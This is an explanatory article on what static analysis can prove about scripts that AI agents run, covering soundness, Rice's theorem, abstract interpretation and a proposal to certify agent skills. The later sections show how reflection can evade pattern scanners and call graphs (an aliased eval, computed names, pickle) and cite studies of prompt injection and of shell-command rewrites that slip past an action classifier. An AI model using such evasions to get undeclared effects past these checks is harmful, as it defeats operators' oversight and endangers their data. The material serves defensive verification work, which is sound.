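# What static analysis can and cannot prove about scripts run by AI agents: reflection and over-approximation

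## Scripts run by AI agents and what static analysis can promise about them

Static program analysis automatically derives facts about a program's behaviour from its text, without running the program. Compilers have used it since the early 1960s to produce faster code, and later tools use it to find bugs or prove that certain bugs are absent. A newer proposal applies it to AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses the actions. An analyser would check each script before the agent runs it, and reject any script that might do something nobody permitted.

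An AI agent can get scripts from a skill, a package of instructions and scripts that it loads to perform a kind of task. According to *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026), a skill usually consists of a file of prose instructions named SKILL.md and any number of scripts, in Python, shell or another language, for the agent to call. An agent can also write a script itself, such as a dozen lines of Python to compute a total or convert a file for a user. Or it can issue a shell command, a line of text for the operating system's command interpreter, which may itself be a small program. In every case, the script's text exists before the script runs, if only for a fraction of a second, and often no human reads it.

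Checking a script's text before it runs is one of several possible safeguards. A person can approve each action, and Metere's design requires this for every irreversible action until someone has verified the skill. Someone can also test the script, but tests cover only the inputs that the tester tried. Møller and Schwartzbach (2025), in the Aarhus University textbook *Static Program Analysis*, quote Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. A sandbox, which blocks forbidden effects while the program runs, covers every input, but it may stop a script when only half the files have been moved, whereas a check beforehand rejects a script before it has done anything.

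The check applies to scripts, which have a fixed text in a language with known rules. It does not apply to the model that picks them because, as Metere points out, a model's output depends on its weights, the prompt and the sampling, and no analyser of programming languages yields anything useful about that.

### Effects, and the constructs that hide them

An effect is a change to, or a reading of, something outside the program, such as a file write or a network request. The declared effects of a script, D for short, are the set of effects that it is permitted to have. Here is a short script that an agent might write to add up a column of figures:

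```python
total = 0.0
with open("data.csv") as source:
    for line in source:
        name, amount = line.split(",")
        total = total + float(amount)
with open("out/summary.csv", "w") as target:
    target.write("total," + str(total) + "\n")
```

Suppose its D contains two effects, "read data.csv" and "write out/summary.csv". A reader can see at a glance that the script keeps to them, because both file names stand in the text and so does every operation. Python also has constructs for which this is not so. One harmless line for each kind:

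```python
eval("2 + 3")                       # runs code held in a string
getattr("report", "up" + "per")()   # finds code by a computed name
__import__("math").sqrt(9)          # loads code while the script runs
subprocess.run(["date"])            # starts another program
```

The `eval` line returns 5, and the related `exec` works the same way on whole statements. The `getattr` line builds the name `upper`, looks up the string method by that name and returns "REPORT". Both are reflective constructs, which are language features that run code built from data or find code by a name computed at run time. The broader term, dynamic feature, also covers loading code at run time and starting other programs.

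Everything in these four lines is constant, so an analyser could work out the result. That becomes difficult when the string comes from a file or a web page. *A Library for Representing Python Programs as Graphs for Machine Learning* (2022) describes its tool's analysis as "best-effort" because `eval` and `exec` can execute code that does not exist until the program runs. Python programs can also redefine operators while running, so a plain addition may have effects that the tool misses.

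### The exact set and the computed set

The exact effect set of a script p, written E(p), is the set of effects that some run of p causes on some input. The script keeps to its permissions on every input exactly when E(p) ⊆ D, where D is the set of permitted effects.

E(p) contains every effect that p may have. If a script deletes a log file only on Fridays, its E(p) includes the deletion whatever day it runs. An analyser that rejects this script because D contains no deletion is correct, even if tonight's run would have deleted nothing.

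Ê(p), with a hat, is the set that an analyser computes from the text. The analyser is sound if Ê(p) contains E(p) for every script p. Such a set is an over-approximation: it holds every effect that the script can have, and perhaps some that it cannot. The whole value of the check lies in one chain of inclusions:

E(p) ⊆ Ê(p) ⊆ D, and therefore E(p) ⊆ D.

Soundness guarantees the left-hand inclusion. The analyser tests the right-hand one by comparing two sets it already has. If the test succeeds, no input can make the script produce an undeclared effect. If the test fails, the script may be able to produce one, or the undeclared effects may appear only in Ê(p) and never occur when the script runs.

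So an analyser can go wrong in two ways. A missed effect is one that the script can have and the analyser does not report; a sound analyser has none. A false alarm is the rejection of a script that would in fact have kept to its declared effects, and soundness gives no protection against those. (The word "sound" needs some care. Møller and Schwartzbach note that for an automated testing tool it has the reverse meaning, namely that every error the tool reports is genuine, though it may miss others.)

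Metere writes that for mainstream scripting languages E(p) is finite and computable, and that existing analysers already produce it. This cannot be right about the exact set. A script that writes to whatever path the user types has as many possible effects as there are paths, and Rice's theorem, known since the 1950s, rules out computing the exact set in general. Existing analysers can produce at best Ê(p), but Metere's method needs only that, so the error does not affect it.

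### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem, from 1953, is about properties of a program's behaviour rather than its text, meaning properties that two programs share whenever they behave alike. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether that program has it. The theorem applies to languages that can express any computation, as Python and nearly all ordinary programming languages can.

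Its classical form concerns inputs and outputs, but the reason behind it carries over to effects. Møller and Schwartzbach explain it with a variable that changes its value only if a certain computation ends. An undeclared file serves as well:

```python
simulate(j)
open("out/extra.csv", "w")
```

Here `simulate` stands for a pure calculation that imitates the j-th Turing machine (a simple mathematical model of a computer), started on empty input, for as long as that machine runs. If machine j halts, the script then writes `out/extra.csv`. If it never halts, the calculation runs forever and the script never writes the file. An analyser that could always decide whether E(p) contains this write could therefore decide, for every j, whether machine j halts, which Alan Turing proved no algorithm can do.

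Møller and Schwartzbach prove that no analysis can decide whether a program may fail, even if it only has to work on programs that halt on every input. The same limit applies to effects. We can change the script to read a number n, simulate machine j for at most n steps, and write the file only if the machine has halted by then. Every run now ends, but the write still belongs to E(p) exactly when machine j halts.

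The difficulty arises even without Turing machines or loops. For example, a script might read three integers x, y and z and delete a file if x³ + y³ + z³ = 42. Whether any such integers exist was an open problem from 1954 until 2019, when, as Møller and Schwartzbach recount, more than a million hours of computing showed that they do. An analyser that reported "deletion possible" in 2010 would have been right, but nobody at the time could have known whether the report was a false alarm.

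The theorem rules out an analyser that always finishes, always answers yes or no, and is always right about the behaviour of every program. Over-approximation avoids this limit because the analyser answers only "definitely not" or "maybe". For the `simulate` script, a sound analyser puts the write into Ê(p) whatever j is. It finishes and misses nothing, but it raises a false alarm for each j whose machine runs for ever.

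Taken to the extreme, this escape is worthless. An analyser that returned ⊤ ("top", meaning any effect is possible) for every script would be sound, but it would reject every script unless D permitted everything. A useful analyser must keep Ê(p) small while still including all of E(p). Since no analyser is exact, a more precise one is always possible. According to Møller and Schwartzbach, the field calls this its full employment theorem.

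A search can always decide whether the word `eval` occurs in a script, because the text is finite. Whether a given call of `eval` is reachable, meaning that some run can arrive at it, is a question about behaviour rather than text. If the call comes after `simulate(j)`, this question becomes the halting problem again.

The easy question is a poor stand-in for the hard one. The word may occur in a comment, or in a function that nothing calls. It may also be absent while the construct is present:

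```python
getattr(__import__("builtins"), "ev" + "al")("2 + 3")
```

This line runs `eval`, but a search for the word finds nothing. JavaScript poses a similar problem because its `eval` is a method of an object, not a separate instruction. *JSAI* (2014) describes a JavaScript analyser, designed to be sound, that warns if `eval` could be called. The analyser over-approximates reachability just as Ê(p) over-approximates effects, treating a point as reachable unless the analysis has excluded it. If the analysis excludes every call to `eval`, it proves that no run of the script calls it.

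### Abstract interpretation

*Abstract interpretation* (Cousot and Cousot, 1977) sets out the standard theory for computing sound over-approximations. The analyser goes through the script much as the Python interpreter would, but it tracks summaries instead of values. Where a real run has a total of 412.50, the analyser records only "some number". A summary can be more precise, such as the sign of a number, an interval like [0, 10], or, for file names, a pattern like "anything in out/". Each summary stands for a set of values, and it is correct if the real value always lies in that set.

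The summaries form a lattice, an ordering from more specific to less specific in which any two summaries have a join, the most specific summary that covers both, and a meet, the least specific summary that both cover. The top element, ⊤, covers everything. The bottom element, ⊥, covers nothing, so it fits a point that no run reaches. Møller and Schwartzbach begin with a small lattice of signs whose elements are positive, negative, zero, ⊤ and ⊥. The join of "positive" and "zero" is ⊤, because this lattice has no element for "not negative". For effects, the lattice consists of sets, the join is the union, ⊥ is the empty set, and ⊤ is the set of all effects. A sound analyser must return ⊤ when it cannot determine what code a reachable reflective construct will run.

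The analyser then applies a rule, called a transfer function, for each kind of construct, which turns the summary before the construct into the summary after it. In Metere's version, the rule for `open(p, "w")` adds a write effect whose path is the summary of `p`. For two statements in a row, the analyser feeds the first rule's result into the second. For an `if`, the analyser described in *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* (Blanchet, Mauborgne and colleagues, 2003) analyses each branch from the states that its condition allows, then joins the two results.

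Soundness comes down to a condition on each rule separately. Let γ(a) be the set of real program states that the summary a covers, and let S be a statement. Write S(X) for the states that S can produce from a set of states X, and S♯(a) for what the rule makes of a. The condition is

S(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(S♯(a)).

This condition means that actually executing a statement from any state covered by the earlier summary leads to a state covered by the later one. If every rule meets this condition, induction over the structure of the program extends it to the whole script. Nobody has to prove anything about the particular script, so the method can handle one that an agent has just written.

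False alarms arise when a summary is too coarse for the question. Suppose a script reads a whole number n from its input and contains `if n * n < 0:` followed by a write to an undeclared file. No run performs the write. But in the lattice of signs n is ⊤, and the multiplication rule turns ⊤ times ⊤ into ⊤, so the analyser cannot exclude the branch and adds the write to Ê(p). A special rule for squares would remove this alarm, but others would remain.

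Loops need an extra step because the number of iterations may depend on the input. The analyser applies the rules for the loop body, joins the result to the summary at the head of the loop, and repeats until the summary stops changing. The summary is then a fixed point, so repeating the step again would add nothing. This process is guaranteed to end if the rules are monotone, meaning that a more precise input never leads to a less precise output, and the lattice has finite height, meaning that no chain of ever larger summaries is infinite. If the analyser starts from ⊥, it then stops at the least fixed point, which is the most precise solution the rules allow.

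Intervals do not meet the condition on height. Møller and Schwartzbach give a program that sets y to 0 and adds 1 in every round of a loop whose length depends on the input. The interval for y grows to [0, 1], [0, 2], [0, 3] without end. Widening forces the analysis to stop by jumping to a coarser summary. In their example, the end points can only be numbers that occur in the program (0, 1 and 7) or plus or minus infinity. The sequence becomes [0, 1], [0, 7], [0, ∞] and then stops changing.

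Widening usually produces a range that is too large. In the same program, a variable x equals 8 after every round, but widening gives [7, ∞]. A few more passes without widening, known as narrowing, bring the range back to [8, 8]. File names need widening too. If a loop writes out/part1.csv, out/part2.csv and so on, the set of paths grows in every round until the analyser replaces it with a pattern such as "out/part, then anything, then .csv".

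Analysis built on these principles can work very well on restricted programs. École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer* reports that in November 2003 one such analyser, Astrée, proved the absence of run-time errors in the flight control software of the Airbus A340 in 1 hour and 20 minutes. The software was 132,000 lines of C without recursion or dynamic memory allocation. Blanchet and colleagues started from an analyser that raised 1,200 false alarms on their main program, and refined it by hand until 11 remained. Astrée accepts many other C programs but cannot analyse most of them both precisely and efficiently, according to *Static Analysis of Run-Time Errors in Embedded Real-Time Parallel C Programs* (2012).

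### The report script, worked through

The script that adds up data.csv needs none of that refinement. The analyser starts with no effects and goes down the text:

| Step | Summaries afterwards | Effects so far |
|---|---|---|
| `total = 0.0` | total: the number 0 | none |
| `open("data.csv")` | source: a file open for reading | read data.csv |
| loop body, first pass | name and amount: any text; total: any number | read data.csv |
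| loop body, second pass | no change, so a fixed point | read data.csv |
| `open("out/summary.csv", "w")` | target: a file open for writing | read data.csv, write out/summary.csv |
| `target.write(...)` | no change | read data.csv, write out/summary.csv |

The rule for `open` counts the reading and writing when the script opens each file, so the loop and the last line add no effects. If a line of data.csv contains no number, `float` raises an error and the script stops before it writes anything. Such a run has fewer effects, and the computed set still covers them.

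The result is Ê(p) = {read data.csv, write out/summary.csv}. This equals D, so Ê(p) ⊆ D and the analyser accepts the script. If D had contained only the read, the analyser would have correctly rejected the script, because any run on a well-formed file performs the write. Here Ê(p) also happens to equal E(p). This is consistent with Rice's theorem, which rules out a method that is exact on all scripts but allows exact answers on particular ones.

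The proof depends on the accuracy of the analyser's rules. The rule for `open` describes Python's built-in `open`, but a program can reassign that name. The analyser can confirm from the text that the report script does not do this, provided that the script runs in an ordinary interpreter. The addition in the loop is also harmless, because the summaries show that both operands are numbers, so it cannot invoke a redefined operator. However, an analyser that reads only the script cannot tell whether `out/summary.csv` is a symbolic link to a file elsewhere on the machine, in which case the script would write to that other file.

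## A proposal to certify the scripts in agent skills, and what its pass verdict proves

In May 2026 Metere proposed automatically checking every script in an agent skill and attaching the result to the skill as a certificate. An analyser would compute which effects each script could have and compare them with the effects that the skill declares. It would also apply a strict rule to reflective constructs such as `exec`, so the operator (whoever runs the agent) could also conclude from a pass that no run of the script can reach such a construct.

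Metere has a stake in the proposal because the author's company, Metere Consulting, publishes enclawed, the open-source framework that implements it. The only skill that the preprint works through also comes from enclawed.

A companion paper, *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026), defines four levels of verification. A skill starts as UNVERIFIED, and the runtime (the program that carries out the model's requests) needs a person's approval before every irreversible action. At DECLARED, a trusted signer has examined the skill and vouches that its effects stay within D, the set it declares. At TESTED, the skill has also passed trial runs in which agents with destructive instructions tried to delete and alter files, and the log of approved actions matched what had happened to the files. FORMAL requires a machine-checkable proof that the skill's behaviour stays within D. The companion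 paper had no method for producing such a proof and called the level aspirational.

From DECLARED upwards, the runtime no longer prompts a person about an irreversible action that D covers. It treats a skill at FORMAL, the top level, exactly as it treats a TESTED one, but FORMAL gives a better reason to believe that D is accurate.

### Method A

Of Metere's three methods, only Method A analyses scripts. Method B attaches a condition to the runtime's function for carrying out tool calls, so that the runtime rejects any request from the model for a capability outside D. Method C searches every session of up to about 100 requests for one in which something outside the program changes without a matching approved entry in the log.

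In Method A, an effect is a pair: a capability and its argument. The companion paper lists nine capabilities: reaching a network host, reading a file, writing reversibly, writing irreversibly, calling a named tool, starting a process, posting to a channel, paying, and changing the structure of a database or configuration. The argument is a summary, such as a pattern for file paths or host names, or an interval for numbers. Sets of these pairs form the lattice. For the report script, the method would compute an `fs.read` of data.csv and an `fs.write.irrev` (irreversible write) to out/summary.csv.

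Two details of this lattice need correcting, though neither harms the method. The lattice has infinitely many path patterns and intervals, although Metere calls it finite, and this is why the method needs widening. The test Ê(p) ⊆ D has to mean that D covers every effect in Ê(p). For example, if D permits writes anywhere under out/, a write to out/summary.csv should pass, even though the two patterns are different elements of the lattice.

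The analyser then looks up each call to a library function in a hand-written table for the script's language. The entry for `requests.get(u)`, from a Python library for fetching web pages, adds network access to the host in `u`. The analyser handles loops and recursion in the usual way, by repeating the analysis with widening. A call that starts another program adds ⊤, unless that program is one of the skill's own scripts and the analyser has already examined it.

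Under the strictest rule, if the script can reach `eval`, `exec` or any similar reflective construct, the effect set of the whole script becomes ⊤. There is no exception for harmless strings, so a reachable `exec("2 + 3")` gives the script the same effect set as an `exec` of text from the internet.

Theorem 1 guarantees that if Ê(p) ⊆ D for every script p in the skill, then every effect of these scripts, in any run and on any input, lies in D. Metere proves it only in outline, by induction over the structure of the program. This is the standard argument for abstract interpretation, and it is sound if every rule is sound.

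Metere's mistaken remark that exact effect sets are computable does not affect the theorem. But it is hard to reconcile with the preprint's introduction to model checking, which calls unbounded checking of programs with loops or branches undecidable in general. As Metere's definition is worded, E(p) can be any set that contains all the real effects. Such a set is computable, since ⊤ is one, but it does not have to be exact.

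The words "for every script" also mean that a skill without scripts passes Method A automatically. This is the more common case in practice. In *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) collected all 48,682 skills in ClawHub, the largest public registry, and found executable code in 21,580 (44.3%). The rest are pure prose, so a pass does not show what the agent will do after reading their instructions.

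### Why a pass rules out reachable reflection

In the outline of the proof, Metere briefly remarks that if the analyser still reports Ê(p) ⊆ D, it has shown that reflective constructs are absent or that no run reaches them. This follows from the rules in a few steps.

Let R be the set of points in script p that contain a reflective construct. Let A be the set of points that some run reaches. Let Â be the set of points that the analyser treats as reachable, meaning those whose summary is not ⊥.

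1. If R and Â share a point, then Ê(p) = ⊤. This is the rule for reflective constructs.
2. The script passed, so Ê(p) ⊆ D.
3. D is smaller than ⊤, so Ê(p) is smaller than ⊤ as well.
4. From steps 1 and 3, R and Â share no point.
5. The analyser is sound, so A ⊆ Â.
6. From steps 4 and 5, R and A share no point.

Step 5 follows from the condition that every rule must meet, which is that the summary at any point a real run reaches must cover the run's state there. Since ⊥ covers no state, no real run can reach a point whose summary is ⊥.

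Given step 6, any reflective construct is either absent from the script's text or present only in code that never runs. The operator cannot tell which from the pass verdict, but the difference does not affect safety.

This conclusion depends on the rule being crude. Suppose a more precise analyser parses the constant string in `exec("2 + 3")`, finds that the code has no effects, and leaves Ê(p) unchanged. It is still sound about effects, because it hasn't missed any, but the script can now pass with an `exec` that runs every time. Analysing the contents of strings therefore reduces false alarms, but a pass no longer shows that reflection is absent. It still shows that the effects stay within D, which is what the operator wanted to know.

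### The report script with an `exec` in it

Suppose that the agent has left some debugging code in the report script:

```python
DEBUG = False
total = 0.0
with open("data.csv") as source:
    for line in source:
        name, amount = line.split(",")
        total = total + float(amount)
if DEBUG:
    exec(name)
with open("out/summary.csv", "w") as target:
    target.write("total," + str(total) + "\n")
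```

After the loop, `name` holds the first column of the last line of data.csv. If `exec(name)` ran, Python would run that text as code. A last line of `__import__("os").remove("data.csv"),0` would delete data.csv.

In this version the `exec` never runs, because `DEBUG` is always `False`. Whether the analyser can detect this depends on its summaries. If they record only that `DEBUG` is a truth value, the analyser must follow both branches of the `if`. It then finds the `exec` reachable, sets Ê(p) to ⊤ and rejects the script. This is a false alarm, since the script's real effects are still one read and one write, both declared.

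With constant propagation, the analyser tracks variables that can hold only one value, so it records `DEBUG` as False. The rule for `if` lets only states in which the condition is true into the branch. No such states exist here, so the summary before `exec` is ⊥. The analyser computes the same two effects as before, and the script passes. A simple text search would still find `exec`, but the analyser has proved that no run reaches it.

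Now replace the first line with these two:

```python
import os
DEBUG = os.environ.get("DEBUG") == "1"
```

The switch is now an environment variable, a named setting that a program receives when it starts. Reading one adds no effect here, because none of the nine capabilities covers it. Constant propagation no longer helps, because the value is not in the script's text. The analyser returns ⊤ and rejects the script, this time correctly, because E(p) covers every run on every input, and the environment is part of the input. Someone who sets `DEBUG` to 1 and supplies the data file above will lose that file.

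An operator who never sets `DEBUG` may find this verdict too strict. The analyser can be given a further assumption, for example that the runtime always starts scripts with an empty environment. The lookup then returns nothing, the comparison is false and the script passes. But the proof now holds only for runs that start this way, so the runtime must ensure that they all do.

The last variant deletes the `if`, so that `exec(name)` runs every time, but sets D to "everything". The analyser computes ⊤ and accepts the script because D is also ⊤. Theorem 1 is still true, since every effect of the script is in the set of all effects. However, step 3 of the derivation fails, so we can't conclude anything about reflection.

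A skill's author can bring this about by declaring every capability with no limits on its arguments. Metere accepts that skills may declare more than they use, because an operator can see the declaration and compare it with what the skill did. That works only if somebody makes the comparison. However, D does not have to be small for the conclusion about reflection to hold. If D permits everything except payments, ⊤ is still larger than D, so a pass still proves that no run reaches `exec`.

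### What a rejection leaves open

When the analyser rejects a script because of ⊤, the operator learns very little. The construct may sit in a branch that never runs, as in the version with `DEBUG = False`, or it may run every time and only add 2 and 3. ⊤ does not identify an effect or a file. An implementation can print the line where it found the construct, but it cannot determine what that line would do, or whether it would do anything.

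A rejection without ⊤ is much more useful. In Metere's worked example, a skill called `summarise-fetched-html` has one Python script, which fetches a page from a host under example.com, stores it in a folder named .cache and reads it back to make a summary. The skill declared network access to hosts under example.com and reading from the folder. Method A found both, and an undeclared write to the folder. The operator could change the script or add the write to D. In the example, the operator adds the write, and the script then passes.

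According to Metere, a review of the skill's prose had not flagged the cache write. Metere expects such findings to be the most common practical benefit, because scripts change and people forget to update the declarations. That is plausible, but the only evidence is one skill from Metere's own framework. If the same script had also contained a reachable `exec`, Ê(p) would have been ⊤, and the analysis would not have identified the cache write separately.

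In the example, the analyser reports the cache write as reversible, but Metere's table classes `open(p, "w")` as an irreversible write. In the companion paper, Metere counts a write as reversible only if it goes through a buffer in the runtime, which can undo it. A script that writes straight to the disk bypasses the buffer. Unless this script uses the buffer in some way the example leaves out, the operator should have had to declare the more serious capability.

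No one has measured how often Method A's rejections would be false alarms on real skills, but the ClawHub study gives some idea. Li and colleagues looked for paths by which input from the agent could reach a call that runs a command or evaluates code, which is a narrower target than reachable reflection. Their tool flagged suspicious skills, and a manual review confirmed such a path in 315 of them. In their other searches, the share of alerts that proved correct ranged from 95.0%, for one kind of risky install command, to 5.1%, for credentials printed to the output. People also found the code paths hard to judge. When a second reviewer independently labelled 150 of them, agreement on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, was 0.62, compared with 0.96 for outdated dependencies.

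The researchers reproduced 22 confirmed flaws in a sandbox and could exploit 21. But when they gave a live agent web pages and documents with hidden instructions, the attack reached a flaw in the skill's own code in only 5.0% of the flagged skills they sampled. These proportions do not apply directly to Method A. The researchers' tool filters out many harmless patterns and is not claimed to be sound, while Method A rejects a script for any reachable `exec`, whatever text it runs. Method A therefore probably rejects more harmless scripts.

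An operator who gets ⊤ can remove the construct or accept a lower level for the skill. Metere advises against seeking FORMAL for skills that need reflection, such as one whose purpose is to run a user's code. This is good advice, because the scripts in a skill like that can do nearly anything, so ⊤ is the correct answer.

Metere adds that reflective constructs are rare in well-curated skills and cites the companion paper's evaluation for this, but that evaluation did not count them. In it, several agents with destructive instructions work on a folder of small files, and a program then checks that the log matches the changes. Without a count of reflective constructs, it is hard to say whether the strict rule would inconvenience a few skills or a large share of them.

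It is also unclear what happens to a skill that fails. In one passage of the methods preprint, Metere has the runtime lower the skill to DECLARED and log the reason, but in another the runtime refuses to load it. The difference matters because a skill at DECLARED still runs, and no person approves its declared actions. Metere notes in discussing Method B that the runtime's check on tool calls does not cover what a script does internally once it has started. Under the first policy, a script with a reachable `exec` could therefore have the effects that the analyser could not rule out.

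### What the proof presupposes

#### The analyser recognises every reflective construct

Step 1 of the derivation works only for constructs that the analyser recognises. Python has many constructs besides `eval` and `exec` that can run code chosen at run time. For example, the standard function `pickle.load`, which restores saved objects from a file, can call any functions named in that file. If the analyser's table lists `pickle.load` only as a file read, a script that uses it can pass and then run whatever the file's author chose.

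Metere suggests building Method A on existing engines and names Semgrep, CodeQL and Pyright. At least the first of these does not provide what the theorem needs. According to Semgrep's *Dataflow analysis engine overview*, the engine gives no guarantee of soundness and ignores what `eval`-like functions do to the state of the program. If it meets a construct that it does not support, it skips the construct and carries on. One could add a rule that returns ⊤ for every call to `eval`, but the engine does not track the individual elements of a list, so such a rule could miss this call:

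```python
tools = [eval]
tools[0]("2 + 3")
```

A safer design would instead list the constructs that the analyser fully understands and return ⊤ for everything else. Metere's description of ⊤ as the answer for any construct that the analyser cannot summarise suggests this approach. It would raise more false alarms, because the analyser would reject harmless scripts that use unlisted constructs. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026), which presents a similar analyser named SkillFortify, is more cautious than Metere about the guarantee itself. It limits its soundness theorem to a catalogue of modelled behaviours that it describes as "necessarily partial".

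#### The call graph misses no call

The analyser decides which functions can run by following a call graph, its record of which function may call which. If the graph lacks a call, the analyser may take live code for dead code, and any `exec` inside it goes unnoticed. Reflection is a common reason for missing calls:

```python
def debug():
    exec(name)

globals()["de" + "bug"]()
```

The last line looks up the function `debug` in the table of names that the script defines, and calls it. No ordinary call reaches `debug`, so an analyser that does not resolve the lookup will conclude that the function never runs.

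The analyser can prove that no run reaches a reflective construct as long as it recognises every such construct when it gets to one. The proof looks circular, because it requires a complete call graph, and showing that the graph is complete requires showing that there is no reflection. But suppose that a script has passed and some run of it nevertheless reaches a reflective construct, and take the first one it reaches. Until then the run has used only ordinary calls, all of which are in the graph. The analyser must therefore have followed the same path, found the construct and returned ⊤, which contradicts the pass. In the example, it would return ⊤ at the lookup in the last line and would never need the missing call to `debug`.

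So the call graph has to be complete only for ordinary calls. Even this takes care, because some calls do not appear in the source code. *Soundly Handling Static Fields* (Hubert and Pichardie, 2010) examines one such case, the Java class initialiser, which is code that runs automatically when the program first uses a class. The order in which initialisers run depends on the program's execution path, and no algorithm can determine it in general. In one of the paper's examples, class A sets its field `CST` to `B.SIZE`, and class B sets `SIZE` to `A.CST + 5`. `CST` ends up as 5 if the program uses A first, and as 0 if it uses B first.

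If a reflective call runs only when `A.CST` equals 5, an analyser that ignores initialisers would use the field's default value of 0 and might treat the call as dead code. Hubert and Pichardie avoid such errors by adding a possible call to the initialiser at every instruction that could trigger it. The initialisation order remains undecidable, but soundness requires only that the analysis include every call that might happen.

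Python also makes method calls that aren't written out in the code. A `with` statement calls two methods of its object, a `for` loop calls a method to get the next item, and a plus sign calls a method for addition. The report script contains all three, and the analyser can leave these calls out only because the objects are ordinary files and numbers.

#### The table is right about libraries

In the standard interpreter, the functions `open` and `float` are compiled C code, so an analyser of Python has no Python source to read for them. It relies on the entries in its table instead, and Theorem 1 assumes that these entries are correct.

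Entries can be wrong in ways that are easy to overlook. Metere's entry for `requests.get(u)` adds only access to the host in `u`. But this function follows redirects by default, so a server under example.com can send it to any other host. The worked skill fetches its page with this library. Unless its script turns redirects off, it can contact hosts outside D, an effect missing from the three the analyser reports.

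If the analyser also followed calls into the source of the libraries, it would return ⊤ for many harmless programs. These programs use Python's own `dataclasses` module, which writes the text of new methods and runs it with `exec`. Someone has to examine each such module by hand and write a reliable summary for the analyser to use instead, and do so again whenever a new version changes the module's behaviour.

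#### The analysed text is the text that runs

Metere deals with this more thoroughly than with the other presuppositions. Each time the runtime starts, it runs Method A again on the skill's scripts and compares the result with the one in the certificate. After that the scripts stay fixed. Under the companion paper's rules, any attempt by the agent to change a loaded skill counts as an irreversible action that must go through the approval process, and a changed skill must be verified again before the next session.

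These rules protect the files in the skill but not the libraries that a script loads. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes how a script that does not fix its library versions can install the newest ones when it runs, so it may use code that did not exist at the time of the analysis.

The rules also do not cover code that the agent writes during a session. The report script is an example, if an agent wrote it in response to a request. An operator could run Method A on such a script just before it starts, but the certificate applies to skills that the runtime loads at the beginning of a session, and verification levels never rise after that.

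An experiment in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (Taneja and Weber, 2026) suggests how much of an agent's activity falls outside the files. Taneja and Weber work for Pheo, a company that makes a tool for checking each action as the agent takes it, so they have an interest in finding a gap. They had an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 follow the instructions of 39 skills in a sandbox and recorded the 144 commands it ran. Only 2 appeared word for word in the skill's documentation. More importantly, 50 (34.7%) belonged to a class of action that no code block in the documentation contained.

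The result is less alarming than it sounds, because all 50 commands were in the most general class, ordinary shell commands, and none was in a more serious class than the document suggested. The experiment also covered commands in the instructions, not separate script files. If an agent runs `python3 scripts/report.py`, it runs the file exactly as the analyser read it. So the assumption is reasonable for the scripts in a skill, but mostly false for the commands an agent composes after reading the skill's prose.

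#### The interpreter and its surroundings are as assumed

The same code can behave differently in different interpreters. In Python 3, `input()` returns what the user types as a string. In Python 2, it evaluated that text as code, so a line that is harmless in Python 3 was a reflective construct. An analyser must therefore use the semantics of the interpreter that will run the script.

It must also account for what happens before the script's first line runs. When Python starts, it runs a module named `sitecustomize` if it finds one. That module could replace the built-in `open` with a different function, and the report script would then have effects that appear nowhere in its text. Environment variables can affect a script even if it never mentions them. For instance, the `requests` library reads the address of a proxy server from the environment and sends its traffic there. The file system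 can also turn a permitted path into a forbidden one, as with the symbolic link in the out/summary.csv example.

Metere assumes that the runtime is correct and says the proof does not cover changes to the outside world between approval and execution. An operator can make these assumptions more realistic by starting every script in a fresh environment with a fixed interpreter and libraries. The proof then applies only to that environment.

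#### The analyser itself is correct

All of this assumes that the analyser works as its designers intended. Metere acknowledges that analysers have bugs, and has the certificate record which version produced the result. The design follows the idea of proof-carrying code, in which the producer of a program supplies a proof and the user checks it with a small, simple program. Method A's certificate contains the computed effects instead of such a proof, and the runtime checks them by running the same analyser again. This catches a script that has changed since the analysis, but if the analyser missed an `exec` the first time, it will miss it again. This is a real risk because the version of Method A in enclawed finds reflective constructs by matching patterns in the text.

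## Skill scanners that look for known patterns

In enclawed, the module that carries out Method A searches each script with regular expressions, or text patterns. It has one set of patterns for Python, one for shell and one for JavaScript and TypeScript. If a pattern for `eval`, `exec` or another listed reflective construct matches, the module returns ⊤. Metere calls the verdict "conservative by construction" and says that someone could audit the whole implementation in an afternoon. Operators can replace the module with a heavier analyser.

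Theorem 1 assumes a sound rule for every construct, but a pattern set has rules only for the constructs that somebody listed. Text that matches no pattern adds nothing to Ê(p), so the module treats an unlisted construct as harmless. Metere reports that all 53 unit tests of the implementation pass. Some of them check that the patterns match what they should, but no number of such tests can show that the list is complete.

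### A call that no pattern matches

Suppose that some amounts in data.csv look like `3*4.50`, for three items at the same price. The function `float` raises an error on such text, so an agent might let Python do the multiplication:

```python
number = eval
total = 0.0
with open("data.csv") as source:
    for line in source:
        name, amount = line.split(",")
        total = total + number(amount)
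with open("out/summary.csv", "w") as target:
    target.write("total," + str(total) + "\n")
```

If the data file contains only ordinary amounts, this script is harmless and writes the correct total. Suppose also that the pattern for `eval` is the word followed by an opening bracket. The script contains no such text, so the search finds only the two calls to `open`. The scanner computes the same two effects as it did for the original script and accepts this one. But `number(amount)` runs whatever Python expression is in the second column, so E(p) contains every effect that Python code can have.

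In the previous section, R was the set of points with a reflective construct. Let R′ be the set of points that the patterns match, which may be smaller than R. The rule for ⊤ now applies only at points in R′, so a pass proves only that no run reaches one of them. In this script R′ is empty, so the pass proves nothing about reflection. The guarantee about effects also fails, because Ê(p) no longer contains E(p).

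An abstract interpreter needs no special rule for this alias. After the first line, its summary for `number` is "the function `eval`", so the call in the loop gives ⊤. A coarser summary might record only that `number` could be any function, but the call would still give ⊤. The interpreter rejects the script in both cases.

A pattern for the bare word `eval` would catch this version, but not the earlier example that builds the name by joining two strings. Adding patterns brings R′ closer to R, but a program can compute the name in infinitely many ways.

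Taneja and Weber tested their company's tool, which uses patterns to classify shell commands, on 59 rewrites of risky commands. Each rewrite had the same effect as the original. The tool detected all 35 rewrites that wrapped the command in another shell or chained it to harmless ones. It detected only one of the five that split a word with quotation marks, and none of the three that downloaded a file in one command and ran it in another. Better patterns would not help with those three, because the danger comes from the combination of commands and the tool checks each command separately.

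### SkillFortify and the scope of its theorem

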